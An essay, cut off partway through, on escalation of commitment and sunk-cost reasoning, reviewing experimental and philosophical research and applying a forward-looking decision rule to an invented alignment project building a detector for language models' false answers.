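# Escalation of Commitment and Sunk-Cost Reasoning in Research Projects

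## What escalation of commitment is, and when persisting is a mistake

Escalation of commitment, or escalation, means persisting with a course of action, or adding resources to it, after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in companies and governments, where the failing course of action might be selling a product nobody buys, building a software system that is years behind schedule or fighting a war. Researchers also have to decide whether to continue projects that seem to be failing. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An alignment project is one bounded piece of that study, such as building a tool that detects when a language model gives a false answer.

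People often confuse escalation with sunk costs. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of what has already been spent on it. Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, describes a tired person who has a $400 concert ticket, cannot get the money back and would have a better evening at home. He thinks many of us would go anyway, knowing as we left that it was the worse choice.

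Nothing in that story is failing, and the concert may be excellent, so the sunk-cost effect can occur without escalation. Escalation can also occur without the sunk-cost effect. A manager may keep a doomed project alive out of overconfidence, or because admitting failure would damage her reputation, without considering the money already spent. Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, list several such motives and conclude that one has to know why somebody continued before calling it a sunk-cost effect. Dustin Sleesman, a management scholar who has reviewed the field twice, wrote a definition for the University of Delaware in which people tend to continue with a negative course of action, "especially when you have invested a ...". The word "especially" leaves room for other causes. De-escalation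 means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action.

The literature is inconsistent about whether escalation is irrational by definition. Jackson and colleagues say that it is, then say a paragraph later that it is not necessarily irrational. It seems better to use the word only for the behaviour and to judge case by case whether the behaviour was a mistake.

### Origins

The Vietnam War was the first famous case of escalation of commitment. In 1965 the American diplomat George Ball warned President Lyndon Johnson that once US troops began to take heavy casualties, the country would find it almost impossible to stop short of its full objectives. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw took the title of his 1976 paper, "Knee deep in the big muddy", from an anti-war song. The paper reports that business students put more money into a failing investment when they had made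 the first choice themselves.

The other stock example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France continued to fund after it was clear that it would lose money. Conversable Economist (2011) traces the phrase "Concorde effect" to the biologists Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle, also in 1976. According to the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster and nearly cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles kept both countries in the project. This was certainly escalation, but it is hard to say how much of it came from anyone's feelings about past spending.

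### The forward-looking rule

An invented example makes the standard advice precise. Two researchers have spent 18 person-months (a person-month is one person's work for a month) on a method for detecting a language model's false answers from the numbers the model computes while producing them. The detector catches 73.5% of false answers, but it is worth nothing unless it catches at least 90%. Finishing would take 12 more person-months. Success would be worth 40 units of value, while spending the same 12 person-months on their best alternative project would yield 12 units.

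Continuing is worth 40p on average, where p is the chance that the detector reaches 90% if they finish the work. Switching is worth 12, so they should continue only if p is greater than 12/40, or 0.30.

This calculation leaves out the 18 months. If the pair counted them at one unit a month, continuing would be worth 40p − 18 and switching would be worth 12 − 18. The 18 cancels because both futures contain the same past. This is the whole case for ignoring sunk costs, and it yields the forward-looking rule, which is to continue only if the expected value of the remaining work exceeds that of the best other use of the same resources. Decision theorists call a more general version of this rule separability. Under separability, as the philosopher Ryan Doody (2020) explains it in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the choice someone makes partway through a sequence of decisions should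 match the choice they would make if the sequence began at that point.

Under this rule, a project that was not worth starting can still be worth finishing, which people tend to find surprising. At the outset the pair had 30 months of work ahead of them. Those months would have yielded 30 units elsewhere, so the project was worth starting only if its chance of success exceeded 30/40, or 0.75. Suppose the true chance was 0.5 then and is 0.5 now. The pair should not have started, but that is no reason to stop, because the project is worth finishing now that less work remains.

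*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes two opposite mistakes, abandoning a successful course of action too early and persisting too long with a futile one. Only the second has a famous name, the Concorde fallacy. In the example, either mistake can lose the pair an expected 4 units. If p is 0.2 and they carry on, they give up 12 units for an expected 8. If p is 0.4 and they quit, they give up an expected 16 for 12.

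People can apply the rule faithfully and still persist too long. The chance of success needed to justify continuing falls as the remaining work shrinks, so with 6 months to go it would be 0.15. But suppose that the pair spend their 12 months, miss the target and estimate that they need 12 more. They again need a chance above 0.30, and the threshold will be the same at every later review if they keep missing the target and estimating another 12 months. Each decision to continue can look sound while the total time spent grows without limit. To guard against this, they should lower p and raise their estimate of the remaining work each time a forecast fails.

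### How the past can properly matter

Ignoring sunk costs does not mean ignoring history. Past work changes the future in several ways, and the rule counts all of them.

The most obvious reason to persist is that work already done does not have to be done again. Dawkins and Carlisle made this point about animals after the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that parents favour the offspring in which they have invested more. They argued that parents do better to favour an older offspring because it needs less further care. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a later experiment with mice that separated the two explanations. Some mothers nursed eight pups for eight days, then lost four of them a few hours before the researchers introduced a male intruder. Others nursed only four throughout. The first group had invested far more, but defended their remaining pups no more fiercely than the second.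 Mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either group. The mice behaved as if they were responding to how many pups they could still lose, rather than to how much care they had already given.

Skills count as well. The two researchers are better at reading a model's internal activity than they were 18 months ago, which may be why finishing would take them only 12 months. But if the same skill would also help with the other project, it counts toward both options. If it raised the value of the alternative from 12 units to 16, the bar for continuing would rise to 0.40. Switching also takes time. If the researchers had to spend the first two months of a new project reading and setting up, and the alternative therefore yielded only 10 units, the bar would fall to 0.25.

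Past results are also evidence about the odds of success. Suppose the pair began with 30 candidate designs, each taking a person-month to build, and thought there was an even chance that one of them would reach 90%. They built 18 as a first batch and all fell short, the best at 73.5%. The other 12 form a second batch, and they will see its results together. At the start, the probability that a working design existed and was in the second batch was 0.5 × 12/30, or 0.2. The probability that no design worked was 0.5. The first batch ruled out the only other possibility, that it contained a working design, so the chance of success is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, which is slightly too low to justify continuing. Had they been 90% sure at the start that one design would work, the same calculation would give 0.78 and they should clearly continue, even though the sunk costs and results so far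 would be the same.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length a 2007 paper in which the economist McAfee and his co-authors argue that past investment is usually informative, because a project that has absorbed a lot of work without finishing is either closer to success or less likely ever to succeed. The amount spent is uninformative only if the chance of success in the next period, given none so far, never changes. So a person who says "we have put 18 months into this" may be offering evidence about the project's prospects. Whether they are, and whether that evidence is encouraging, depends on what they learned in those months.

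A related defence of sunk-cost reasoning is that past spending can stand in for a forgotten forecast. The economists Baliga and Ely, whose summary Conversable Economist reproduces, model a project that needs two stages of investment and a decision-maker who may have forgotten the original forecast by the second. The size of the first investment then serves as a record of how good the project once looked, though a written forecast would be a better one. Somebody who inherits the detector with no notes could infer that its founders put the odds above 0.75, or they would not have begun. This is weak evidence, because the founders may have been careless and did not know about the score of 73.5% after 18 months.

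### Dilemmas and errors

All of this assumes that the pair can put a number on p. In practice they may have little idea what it is, and an early objection to the whole literature was based on this kind of uncertainty. The prevailing account held that decision-makers put more resources into a failing course of action to justify their earlier choices. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, treated many of these cases as dilemmas. Bowen argued that a decision can be called an error only if the evidence was clear when the person made it. In many supposed cases of escalation the feedback was equivocal, fitting both failure and a slow start. Observers who know the outcome, or experimenters who set it, then describe as "failing" a course of action that looked merely uncertain to the person deciding.

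The detector's score of 73.5% is equivocal in this sense, because it could come from a method that needs one more good idea or from one that will never get past 75%.

*A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) developed the argument with a computer simulation of how people commit and withdraw resources over time. According to an earlier description, the model could generate the familiar pattern of escalation without any decision error. The pattern alone therefore does not prove a mistake, though this result does not show how often real people make one.

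Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested Bowen's idea in an experiment where participants had repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback and others received equivocal feedback. In the second phase, everyone received bad news, and only those who had started with equivocal feedback increased their spending. Similarly, in other experiments that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites, people needed more feedback on profits before they gave up when that feedback was noisier. Some of this persistence is statistically sound, since a single bad result is less informative when results vary a lot. But noise does not obviously justify spending more in response to bad news.

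Jackson and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with Bowen's argument. They gave 110 undergraduates a vignette, a short written scenario in which the participant makes an imagined decision, about a company developing a plane that radar cannot detect. After the first investment, the students learned up to four times that the project was unfinished and needed more money, and each time they could pay or abandon it. According to the fitted estimates, about 98% continued on the first of these occasions and 68% on the fourth. Their confidence fell over time and their anger rose. So people do respond to repeated bad news, but slowly. The 68% were not necessarily mistaken, though, because continuing had also become cheaper. The first decision was about spending $5 million to $10 million, and the last was about spending $1 million to $4 million.

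Bowen's argument has real force when continuing provides information. Suppose four more months of work would show whether the detector can reach 90%. If it can, the pair finish and collect 40 units. If it cannot, they move to the other project with eight months left, worth 8 units. Continuing is now worth 40p + 8(1 − p), which exceeds 12 whenever p is above 0.125. The option to stop partway has lowered the threshold from 0.30. People who continue despite uncertainty may therefore be acting sensibly, provided that the next stretch of work will resolve the uncertainty and that they will stop if the answer is no. If they would not stop, the threshold is still 0.30.

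### Whether past effort can itself be a reason

Bowen defended persistence on the ground that its prospects were unclear. Some philosophers have gone further and defended giving weight to past effort as such. Thomas Kelly did so in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), against received opinion. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), Brian Weatherson wrote that he had thought philosophers came about as close to consensus on the sunk-cost fallacy as on anything. He found several of Kelly's points interesting but was not persuaded about ordinary cases, such as a baseball team that keeps fielding a player because it is paying him $5 million.

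Kelly's main point is that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) repeats one of his examples: if other people have made serious sacrifices for a good cause, one may reasonably want them not to have been made in vain. That wish is about the past, but a present choice can still satisfy it.

A defender of the forward-looking rule can accept this without giving up the rule. If redeeming earlier work has value, that value comes only when the work succeeds, so it counts as one of the future benefits of success. In the example, if redeeming the first 18 months is worth R, the pair should continue if p(40 + R) exceeds 12. Because p multiplies R too, redemption adds little to the case for continuing a project that will probably fail. At p = 0.2, R would have to exceed 20 units, half the value of the detector itself,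 to justify continuing. If the pair continue and the detector fails, they will have worked 30 months in vain instead of 18.

In 1993, Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs as a means of self-control. Someone who knows that she hates to waste money can buy an expensive gym membership so that she will feel obliged to exercise. Doody notes that this can be sensible even if honouring sunk costs is irrational, since she is using a known weakness for a good end. He also limits the argument by distinguishing two reasons for buying an opera ticket. Some people want to bind themselves to go whether or not they feel like it later, while others are betting that they will want to go. Doody suggests that Concorde was a bet, because Britain and France wanted the aircraft only if it would pay. Most research projects look like bets too. The pair wanted to spend 30 months on detection only if that would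 produce a working detector. Binding helps a researcher who would otherwise abandon every hard problem in its third week, but it is a poor reason to finish a project after the bet has gone bad.

Doody's own defence is the most developed. He starts with a test: someone honours sunk costs if they choose one option but would have chosen the other had the costs never been sunk and everything else been the same. An opera-goer honours sunk costs if he drags himself out because he paid $100 for his ticket, but would have stayed home had he found it in the street. The pair could apply the test by imagining that a stranger had handed them the detector that morning, in its present state and with everything known about it, and asking whether they would give it 12 months.

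Doody then asks why people feel this pull in some cases and not in others. Nobody burns down their house to get value from the fire insurance. Losing money doesn't explain the pull either, since someone who is accidentally given an opera ticket instead of a $100 bill in their change feels little pressure to attend. Doody answers that people want to hide what he calls diachronic misfortune, which means having acted over time in a way that turned out worse, in their own judgment, than another sequence of actions open to them. Someone who bought a ticket can go to the opera and then tell a story in which buying it made sense. He argues that it is reasonable for social creatures who depend on others to trust them as teammates to care about such stories, and that acting on this concern need not be irrational so long as nothing weightier opposes it.

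Doody anticipates an obvious objection by asking whether he has defended honouring sunk costs or something else that happens to go along with it. If finishing the detector protects the pair's reputation, that protection is a future benefit, which the forward-looking rule already counts. On this reading, the philosophers have added to the list of things worth counting without changing the rule. I think that is mostly right, and it raises the question of whose benefit counts.

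Looking consistent may benefit the pair, but it doesn't benefit their funder or anyone who needed a working detector or the other project's result.

### Which causes have support

Why people persist is an empirical question, and by 2012 researchers had proposed many causes over about 35 years. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) tested these causes with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the statistical results of many earlier ones. It reviewed more than 160 studies, according to Jackson and colleagues. The causes fall into four groups.

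| Group | Linked to more escalation | Linked to less, or to little change |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Uncertainty about the decision; a good recent trend; a stated preference for the original choice | Less: higher risk; information about what else the resources could do; gathering more information |
| Psychological | Sunk costs; time invested; expertise; confidence; responsibility for the first choice; threat to the ego; closeness to completion | Less: a favourable framing of the information |
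| Social | A strong or cohesive group identity | Little change: public evaluation of the decision; resistance from others |
| Structural | Agency problems, where the person running a project has different interests from those paying for it | Few studies |

Ego threat, the prospect of looking incompetent, was among the strongest predictors of escalation. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that self-justification, or continuing to avoid admitting that an earlier choice was wrong, should be central to explanations of escalation. Jackson and colleagues go further, saying that every psychological cause they list works through self-justification. That seems too strong. An expert may continue because she has better odds than a novice, and a project close to completion needs less additional work and money, which is a good reason to continue under the forward-looking rule. A correlation between any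 of these factors and continuing cannot show why people continued or whether stopping would have been better.

The project group fits the rule rather well, since people escalated less when they had information about other uses of their resources. In the detector example, that information is the 12 for the alternative use. Someone who never writes it down has nothing to compare the detector with.

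Most of the experiments behind these findings used hypothetical scenarios. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that almost none had tested personal responsibility with real consequences for the participants. A student who imagines losing a company's $5 million has not worked on the project for 18 months and has no colleagues waiting to hear whether it succeeded.

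## Money, time and effort already spent

The advantage of hypothetical scenarios is that an experimenter can keep a project's prospects the same, change only what the decision-maker has already spent on it, and see whether the decision changes. In most such experiments, it does. Researchers have had much more trouble finding the effect when participants spend real money.

### How past spending could influence a choice

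The simplest explanation is that people hate waste. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, argued that people who stop paying for something have to admit that the earlier money was wasted, and that they can put off admitting it by continuing. They tried to isolate this motive with a story about TV dinners. The reader buys one on sale for $3, then an identical one at the full price of $5 for a friend, who cancels once both are hot. The reader can eat only one and must throw the other away. The dinners differ only in price, yet 21 of 89 students chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. The other 66 had no preference.

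The economist Richard Thaler proposed that people keep a separate mental account for each purchase or project, an idea known as mental accounting. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) explain in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that the account opens with the purchase and stays open until the benefit arrives. Giving up before then means closing the account at a loss, which is painful, so people continue.

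*To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) models this idea. A person pays a price p for access to something and then decides how long to use it. Using it for a time t brings a benefit f(t) and has a cost c(t), such as effort. If she ignores the price, she stops when another minute would add as much cost as benefit, or f′(t) = c′(t), which does not depend on p. If she keeps a mental account that includes p, and the account shows a loss, each bit of benefit also reduces that loss. She therefore multiplies the benefit by a number λ greater than 1, and stops when λf′(t) = c′(t). With λ = 2, she continues until another minute would add only half as much benefit as cost. A slightly higher price changes her behaviour only around the point she regards as breaking even, not when she is well above or below it.

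Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that people also take more risks when they are behind. In the theory, people judge gains and losses relative to a starting point. A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good, and each additional gain or loss of the same size has less effect, so the first $1,000 lost hurts more than the tenth.

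Thaler applied this curve to a man deciding whether to go out in a blizzard to watch a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of x dollars has a value of −√x, and that sitting in the storm is as bad as losing $4, which has a value of −2. Suppose the game is worth +2. A man with a free ticket is indifferent, because the two cancel. A man who paid $12 for his ticket is at −√12, or about −3.5, if he stays at home. If he goes, his losses come to $16, a value of −4, but the game raises his total to −2, so he goes. The storm lowers his total by only about 0.5, because the ticket had already put him on the flatter part of the curve.

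According to prospect theory, gambles attract people who have already lost something because a further loss adds little pain and a win removes a lot. Arkes and Blumer cite a 1956 finding that racetrack bets on long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many of the bettors were losing. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to losses that are certain. Abandoning a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of avoiding it.

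### The classic experiments

The best-known vignette from Arkes and Blumer is an early version of the story that Jackson and colleagues used. The reader runs an airline company that has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and more economical. Of 48 students asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing the project, 41 said yes. Other students read that the company had not started, and that an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed. In case these students had refused because they thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, the researchers raised the figure to $10 million for a new group, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

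Sunk cost may not account for the whole gap between 85% and 17%, because the first group's plane was also nearly finished.

In a further experiment, 158 students read one of the two original stories and estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those whose company in the story had already invested and 34% among the rest. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism leads people to continue or whether people adopt it afterward to justify their decision. Some of the seven-point difference may also be reasonable, since a plane that is 90% complete is more likely to reach the market than an employee's suggestion.

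Another of their vignettes, about two ski trips, is famous as a purer case of sunk-cost reasoning. The reader has bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and discovers that both are on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, and Arkes and Blumer concluded that the larger sunk cost was influencing many of them. In another version, the reader had won a free choice between the trips from a radio station, and 44 of 86 students (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated the comparison as a weak test of personal involvement, but it also seems to weaken their conclusion about sunk costs. Students picked the expensive trip about as often when they had spent nothing, perhaps because they assumed that a $100 trip must be better, despite what the story told them.

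Their field experiment randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. The researchers dropped six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 discount group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not statistically significant.

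This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The early differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and not on the usual two-tailed tests. A $2 discount lowered attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people were responding to the size of their sunk cost. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add that a price can signal quality, so people who got a discount may have expected worse plays.

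### What the experiments show together

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 effect sizes from research dating from 1976 to 2013, each comparing people who had spent more money with people who had spent less or none. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50), which counts as a medium effect.

They separated two kinds of choice. The ski trips and theatre tickets involve utilisation decisions, about whether to use something already bought. The radar plane involves a progress decision, about whether to invest more in an unfinished project. The effect was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, though this difference could easily be chance. An effect of 0.44 means the average person with a high sunk cost was keener to continue than about 67% of people with a low one.

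The results varied far more than chance would explain, especially for progress decisions. Roth and colleagues warn that their figures are net effects, because experiments that change the sunk cost often change something else too. The 0.44 therefore probably doesn't isolate the effect of sunk costs. Time seemed to have opposite effects on the two kinds of choice. People felt less bound to use a purchase the longer ago they had paid for it, but in progress decisions the sunk-cost effect was larger when a long time separated the first investment from the later one. This comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them could explain it.

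Knowing some economics did not clearly protect people from sunk-cost reasoning. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip problem to students who had never taken an economics course, to psychology students who had, and to a class that had covered sunk costs that same semester. About a third of each group chose Michigan, though this tells us little if the problem barely measures sunk-cost reasoning. Roth and colleagues found no significant difference between people familiar with economic decision-making and everyone else. For progress decisions, their estimate leaned towards some protection but was too imprecise to be conclusive, and only three of their samples consisted of non-students with that background.

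### When the money is real

The evidence for the sunk-cost effect is much weaker when participants have something to gain or lose. Roth and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Friedman and colleagues in which players of a computer game sailed between islands and dug for treasure, both of which used up a limited budget. When deciding whether to keep digging or leave, most players chose sensibly and ignored what they had spent to reach the island.

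Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, studied a choice much closer to the one a research team faces. Participants invested in a project and then decided whether to continue with a second investment. The experimenters varied the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Wibral, Riedl and Negrini, 2020), the task came from previous studies that used hypothetical scenarios. With real money, the standard bias did not appear. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe the result as a reverse sunk-cost effect, in which people who had paid more up front were less committed afterwards.

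Small experiments can miss small effects, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a large one. They had 1,806 people earn some money online and then buy a ticket to a second paid task, counting the zeros in a sequence. The buyers knew that the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned which only after buying it, so they could not infer anything about the task from the price. They could stop whenever they liked, and on average played for 13.8 minutes. Raising the price by $2 made people play for 1.1 minutes longer, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it once the researchers adjusted for demographics.

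The same team then tested sunk time on YouTube. They used a browser extension to make viewers wait zero, five or ten seconds before they could skip an advertisement, across 11,328 videos. A sunk-cost effect would lead people who had waited longer to watch more of the video, but overall they did not. Compared with no wait, the ten-second wait caused 28% more viewers to leave before the video started.

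Field experiments in economics have mostly failed to find the effect too. Charging more for a water purifier in Zambia did not make households use it more, and studies of mosquito nets and extracurricular tutorials also found no effect. An exception is a study in Ecuador, where pupils whose families had to pay for a school uniform attended more often. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues defend the effect on the grounds that these studies all varied the price by giving discounts. In their model, a discount leaves people comfortably ahead, and the price makes no difference when they are in that position. But when they compared discounts with surcharges in their own online experiment, they could not show that the two worked differently.

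Most of these studies, including the one on purifiers in Zambia, concern whether people use something they have paid for, not whether they finish a project, which limits how far the results apply to research. The treasure hunt and the investment task did involve deciding whether to continue something unfinished, and they also showed no sunk-cost effect. The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* similarly describes the effect as well documented in surveys but the behavioural evidence as limited and inconsistent.

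### Whether there is one effect or several

If sunk-cost bias were a single trait, people who choose to finish the radar plane would also tend to choose the Michigan ski trip. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), two researchers at the University of Wrocław tested this on 395 people. They gave the first 198 seven vignettes from the 1985 paper and calculated reliability, a number that approaches 1 when the items all measure the same thing. Researchers normally want at least 0.7, and the seven vignettes scored 0.57. Answers to the ski-trip problem were essentially unrelated to answers about the plane.

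The paper's example item from this first test is the version in which the company has not yet spent anything on the plane, so agreeing to build it is not a sunk-cost error. Mixing such items with real sunk-cost problems would lower the reliability of any scale. The second experiment is more convincing. Its twelve scenarios, six from earlier research and six new ones about everyday decisions, had a reliability below 0.2.

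These results are compatible with a nonzero average effect, because a vignette can shift a group's answers even if it affects different people than another vignette does. The results suggest that researchers have been studying several motives under one name, which might help explain why the 100 effect sizes vary so much. They also make it unwise to label a colleague as prone to sunk-cost thinking on the basis of one decision, such as staying to the end of a bad film.

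Avoiding waste is the most directly tested of the proposed motives. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three small studies from 1996 with 659 people. In the most relevant study, participants imagine that their company has spent $80,000 on a new tent material and is 90% finished when a competitor brings out a better, cheaper tent. They can abandon the project and sell the cloth for $10,000. Some participants read that the cloth would go for scrap, others that a roofer would buy and use it. Both offers pay the same, so a forward-looking decision-maker would treat them alike.

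In the original study, 88% of participants finished the tent if the cloth would otherwise be scrap, and 66% did so if the roofer would use it. The replication found an effect in the same direction but less than half the size, at 0.09 on a scale where 0.1 counts as small. People who answered this scenario rated minimising waste as their most important reason. A second study, about cinema tickets, also replicated with a smaller effect, but a third, about tax software, did not replicate. Dislike of waste seems to be real, but it probably explains only a small part of why people finish bad projects.

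Mental accounting has held up reasonably well as a general theory. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 of its classic problems and found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for three. This lends some support to the idea that people keep mental accounts, but it does not establish that reluctance to close one makes people continue failing projects.

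### Time and effort

A research team spends money, mainly on salaries and computing, but its members put in their own time and effort. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that people largely ignore sunk time. One reason he gave is that people routinely track money but not time.

Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated Soman's studies with 821 Americans. Their paper was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before data collection began. In the first scenario, participants imagined that they had put more money or time into getting a theatre ticket than a rock concert ticket, but would prefer the concert and could attend only one. When they had spent money, 48.2% chose the theatre, compared with 13.3% when they had spent time. This first result agrees with Soman's.

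The second scenario, a progress decision, resembles the choice that researchers face. The reader is developing a rocket engine for a competition, then learns that last year's winner also worked on a rocket engine. Switching to a solar-powered pump would take the same amount of further work as finishing the engine. Among people who had already put time into the engine, 34.5% stayed with it, compared with 7.1% of those who had not. When the investment was money instead of time, the figures were 31.0% and 10.9%. Soman's original study had found no effect of time in this scenario, with 20.4% against 19.0%.

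This is better evidence about projects than the radar plane, because the remaining work is equal in the story. The choice is still hypothetical, and about two-thirds of the people with a sunk cost switched anyway. The researchers also excluded 527 people, mostly for failing comprehension questions, though including them did not change the conclusions. In the reviews published with Chambers (2023), *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, Soman suggested that people may think more flexibly about time than about most other resources. Another reviewer, Christopher Olivola, said his own research had found that people honour other people's sunk time as well as their own.

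Effort is harder to study because it usually takes time as well. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with real mental work, one with 36 people in person and one with 89 online. Participants repeatedly decided whether to invest effort in small "projects". For each project, they saw how hard the next arithmetic problem would be and the chance (40%, 50% or 60%) that the project would succeed. They expected to earn $1 for each success among five projects picked at random. Some projects ended after one problem. Others turned out to need a second, and participants saw its difficulty and a new chance of success before deciding whether to go on.

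People were more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. This was true of 84% of participants in the first experiment and 92% in the second. The difficulty of the first problem mattered only when the next one was hard, and then people who had already done a hard problem were more likely to continue.

Some of the behaviour behind these percentages may be sensible. At the start of a project, a participant who says yes might have to solve two problems. After the first problem only one is left, so continuing takes less work than starting did, and is also the better choice under the forward-looking rule.

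Comparing hard first problems with easy ones avoids this difficulty, since both groups have one problem left. But people only solve a hard first problem if they agreed to do it, and those who don't much mind hard problems will probably accept the next one too. The analysis allowed for differences in participants' general willingness to work, but not in how much they disliked hard problems in particular. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including that solving a hard problem makes people more confident about the next, and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate effort from time. The experiments show that people become more willing to continue once they have started, but are less convincing on whether past effort is the reason.

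### How much damage the effect does

Even someone who accepts all of this could doubt that sunk costs do much harm outside the laboratory. Famous failures tend to have other explanations, such as the politics and legal obligations that helped keep Concorde going. The theatre-goers stopped behaving differently after about six months. In the largest experiment with real money, an extra $2 of sunk cost increased persistence by about one minute.

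There are some reasons not to dismiss the effect. For progress decisions, Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies than in hypothetical scenarios. A sceptic would expect the reverse, though the comparison rests on few surveys and field studies. Real projects also take years of work, a far larger investment than a $2.50 ticket. No experiment has come close to reproducing that, so the effect after 18 months of work could be larger than the small effects found in the laboratory.

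Sunk costs can also do harm when people use them as an argument, whether or not they sway anyone's private judgement. In 1981 Congress was reviewing the funding of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project. Senator Denton said that ending it after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer concede that he and his allies may have had other motives, but note that they chose this argument to defend the project in public. Anyone who wants to keep a project for a less respectable reason can use the same argument.

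The sceptics seem mostly right about the size of the effect. Sunk costs alone are unlikely to keep a clearly hopeless project going for years, but they are more likely to matter when the decision is close.

### What this predicts for the detector

The two researchers with the false-answer detector face a close decision. They should continue if its chance of success is above 0.30, and based on their results so far, that chance is about 0.29.

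Suppose they keep a mental account for the detector and count each month of work as one unit. After 18 months the account is at −18. If they spend 12 more months on it, it ends at +10 if they succeed and −30 if they fail. If they switch, they close it at −18, and the other project breaks even in its own account because it returns 12 units for 12 months of work. If they choose the option with the higher average total, they will continue when 10p − 30(1 − p) is greater than −18, which means when p is above 0.30. The threshold is the same under the forward-looking rule.

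Suppose that their feelings about both gains and losses grow only with the square root of the amount, as feelings about losses did in the blizzard example. Continuing then has a value of 3.16p − 5.48(1 − p) and switching has a value of −4.24, so they will continue whenever p is above about 0.14. Two newcomers with the same feelings, who got the same detector with the same prospects for free, would start from zero. They would end at +28 or −12 if they continued and at 0 if they switched, so they would continue only if p were at least 0.40.

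The square-root curve is invented, and the experiments suggest a weaker effect. If having worked on the detector inflated the pair's estimate of its chances by seven percentage points, the gap in the radar-plane experiment, they would continue whenever the true chance was above 0.23. This would be a mistake only if the true chance was between 0.23 and 0.30, and they would then lose at most 2.8 units, compared with the 12 that the other project would bring. At their actual odds, they would lose about 0.6 units. That loss is modest for one decision, but the same inflated estimate can mislead them again if the detector misses its target and they need another 12 months.

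The three explanations also predict different behaviour. If the pair mainly dislike waste, they should find it easier to stop when another team can use their test data, even if they gain nothing from it themselves. If they are avoiding a loss in a mental account, they may be happy to move to new work as long as they can call it the second phase of the detector. If they are taking risks because they feel behind, they will be drawn to a radical new design that might reach 90% in one step, and lose interest in a safer one that would reach 80%. That preference would be hard to recognise as a bias, because 80% is worth nothing to them and the radical design might be their best option.

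## Responsibility for the first choice, and identity tied to a research agenda

Self-justification applies only to people who chose the project that went wrong, whereas anyone can dislike waste or hate to close a mental account at a loss. The theory therefore predicts that the people who made the choice will persist in cases where a successor with the same information would stop. This prediction makes it easier to test than most explanations of escalation. Psychologists have been testing it since 1976, and the most famous result has not held up well.

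### How self-justification could work

When a researcher freely chooses a project and later gets bad news about it, the news conflicts with her view of herself as somebody who makes good decisions. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. She could end the discomfort by accepting that she chose badly, or she could invest more, which lets her keep believing that the project will succeed and that she was right to start it.

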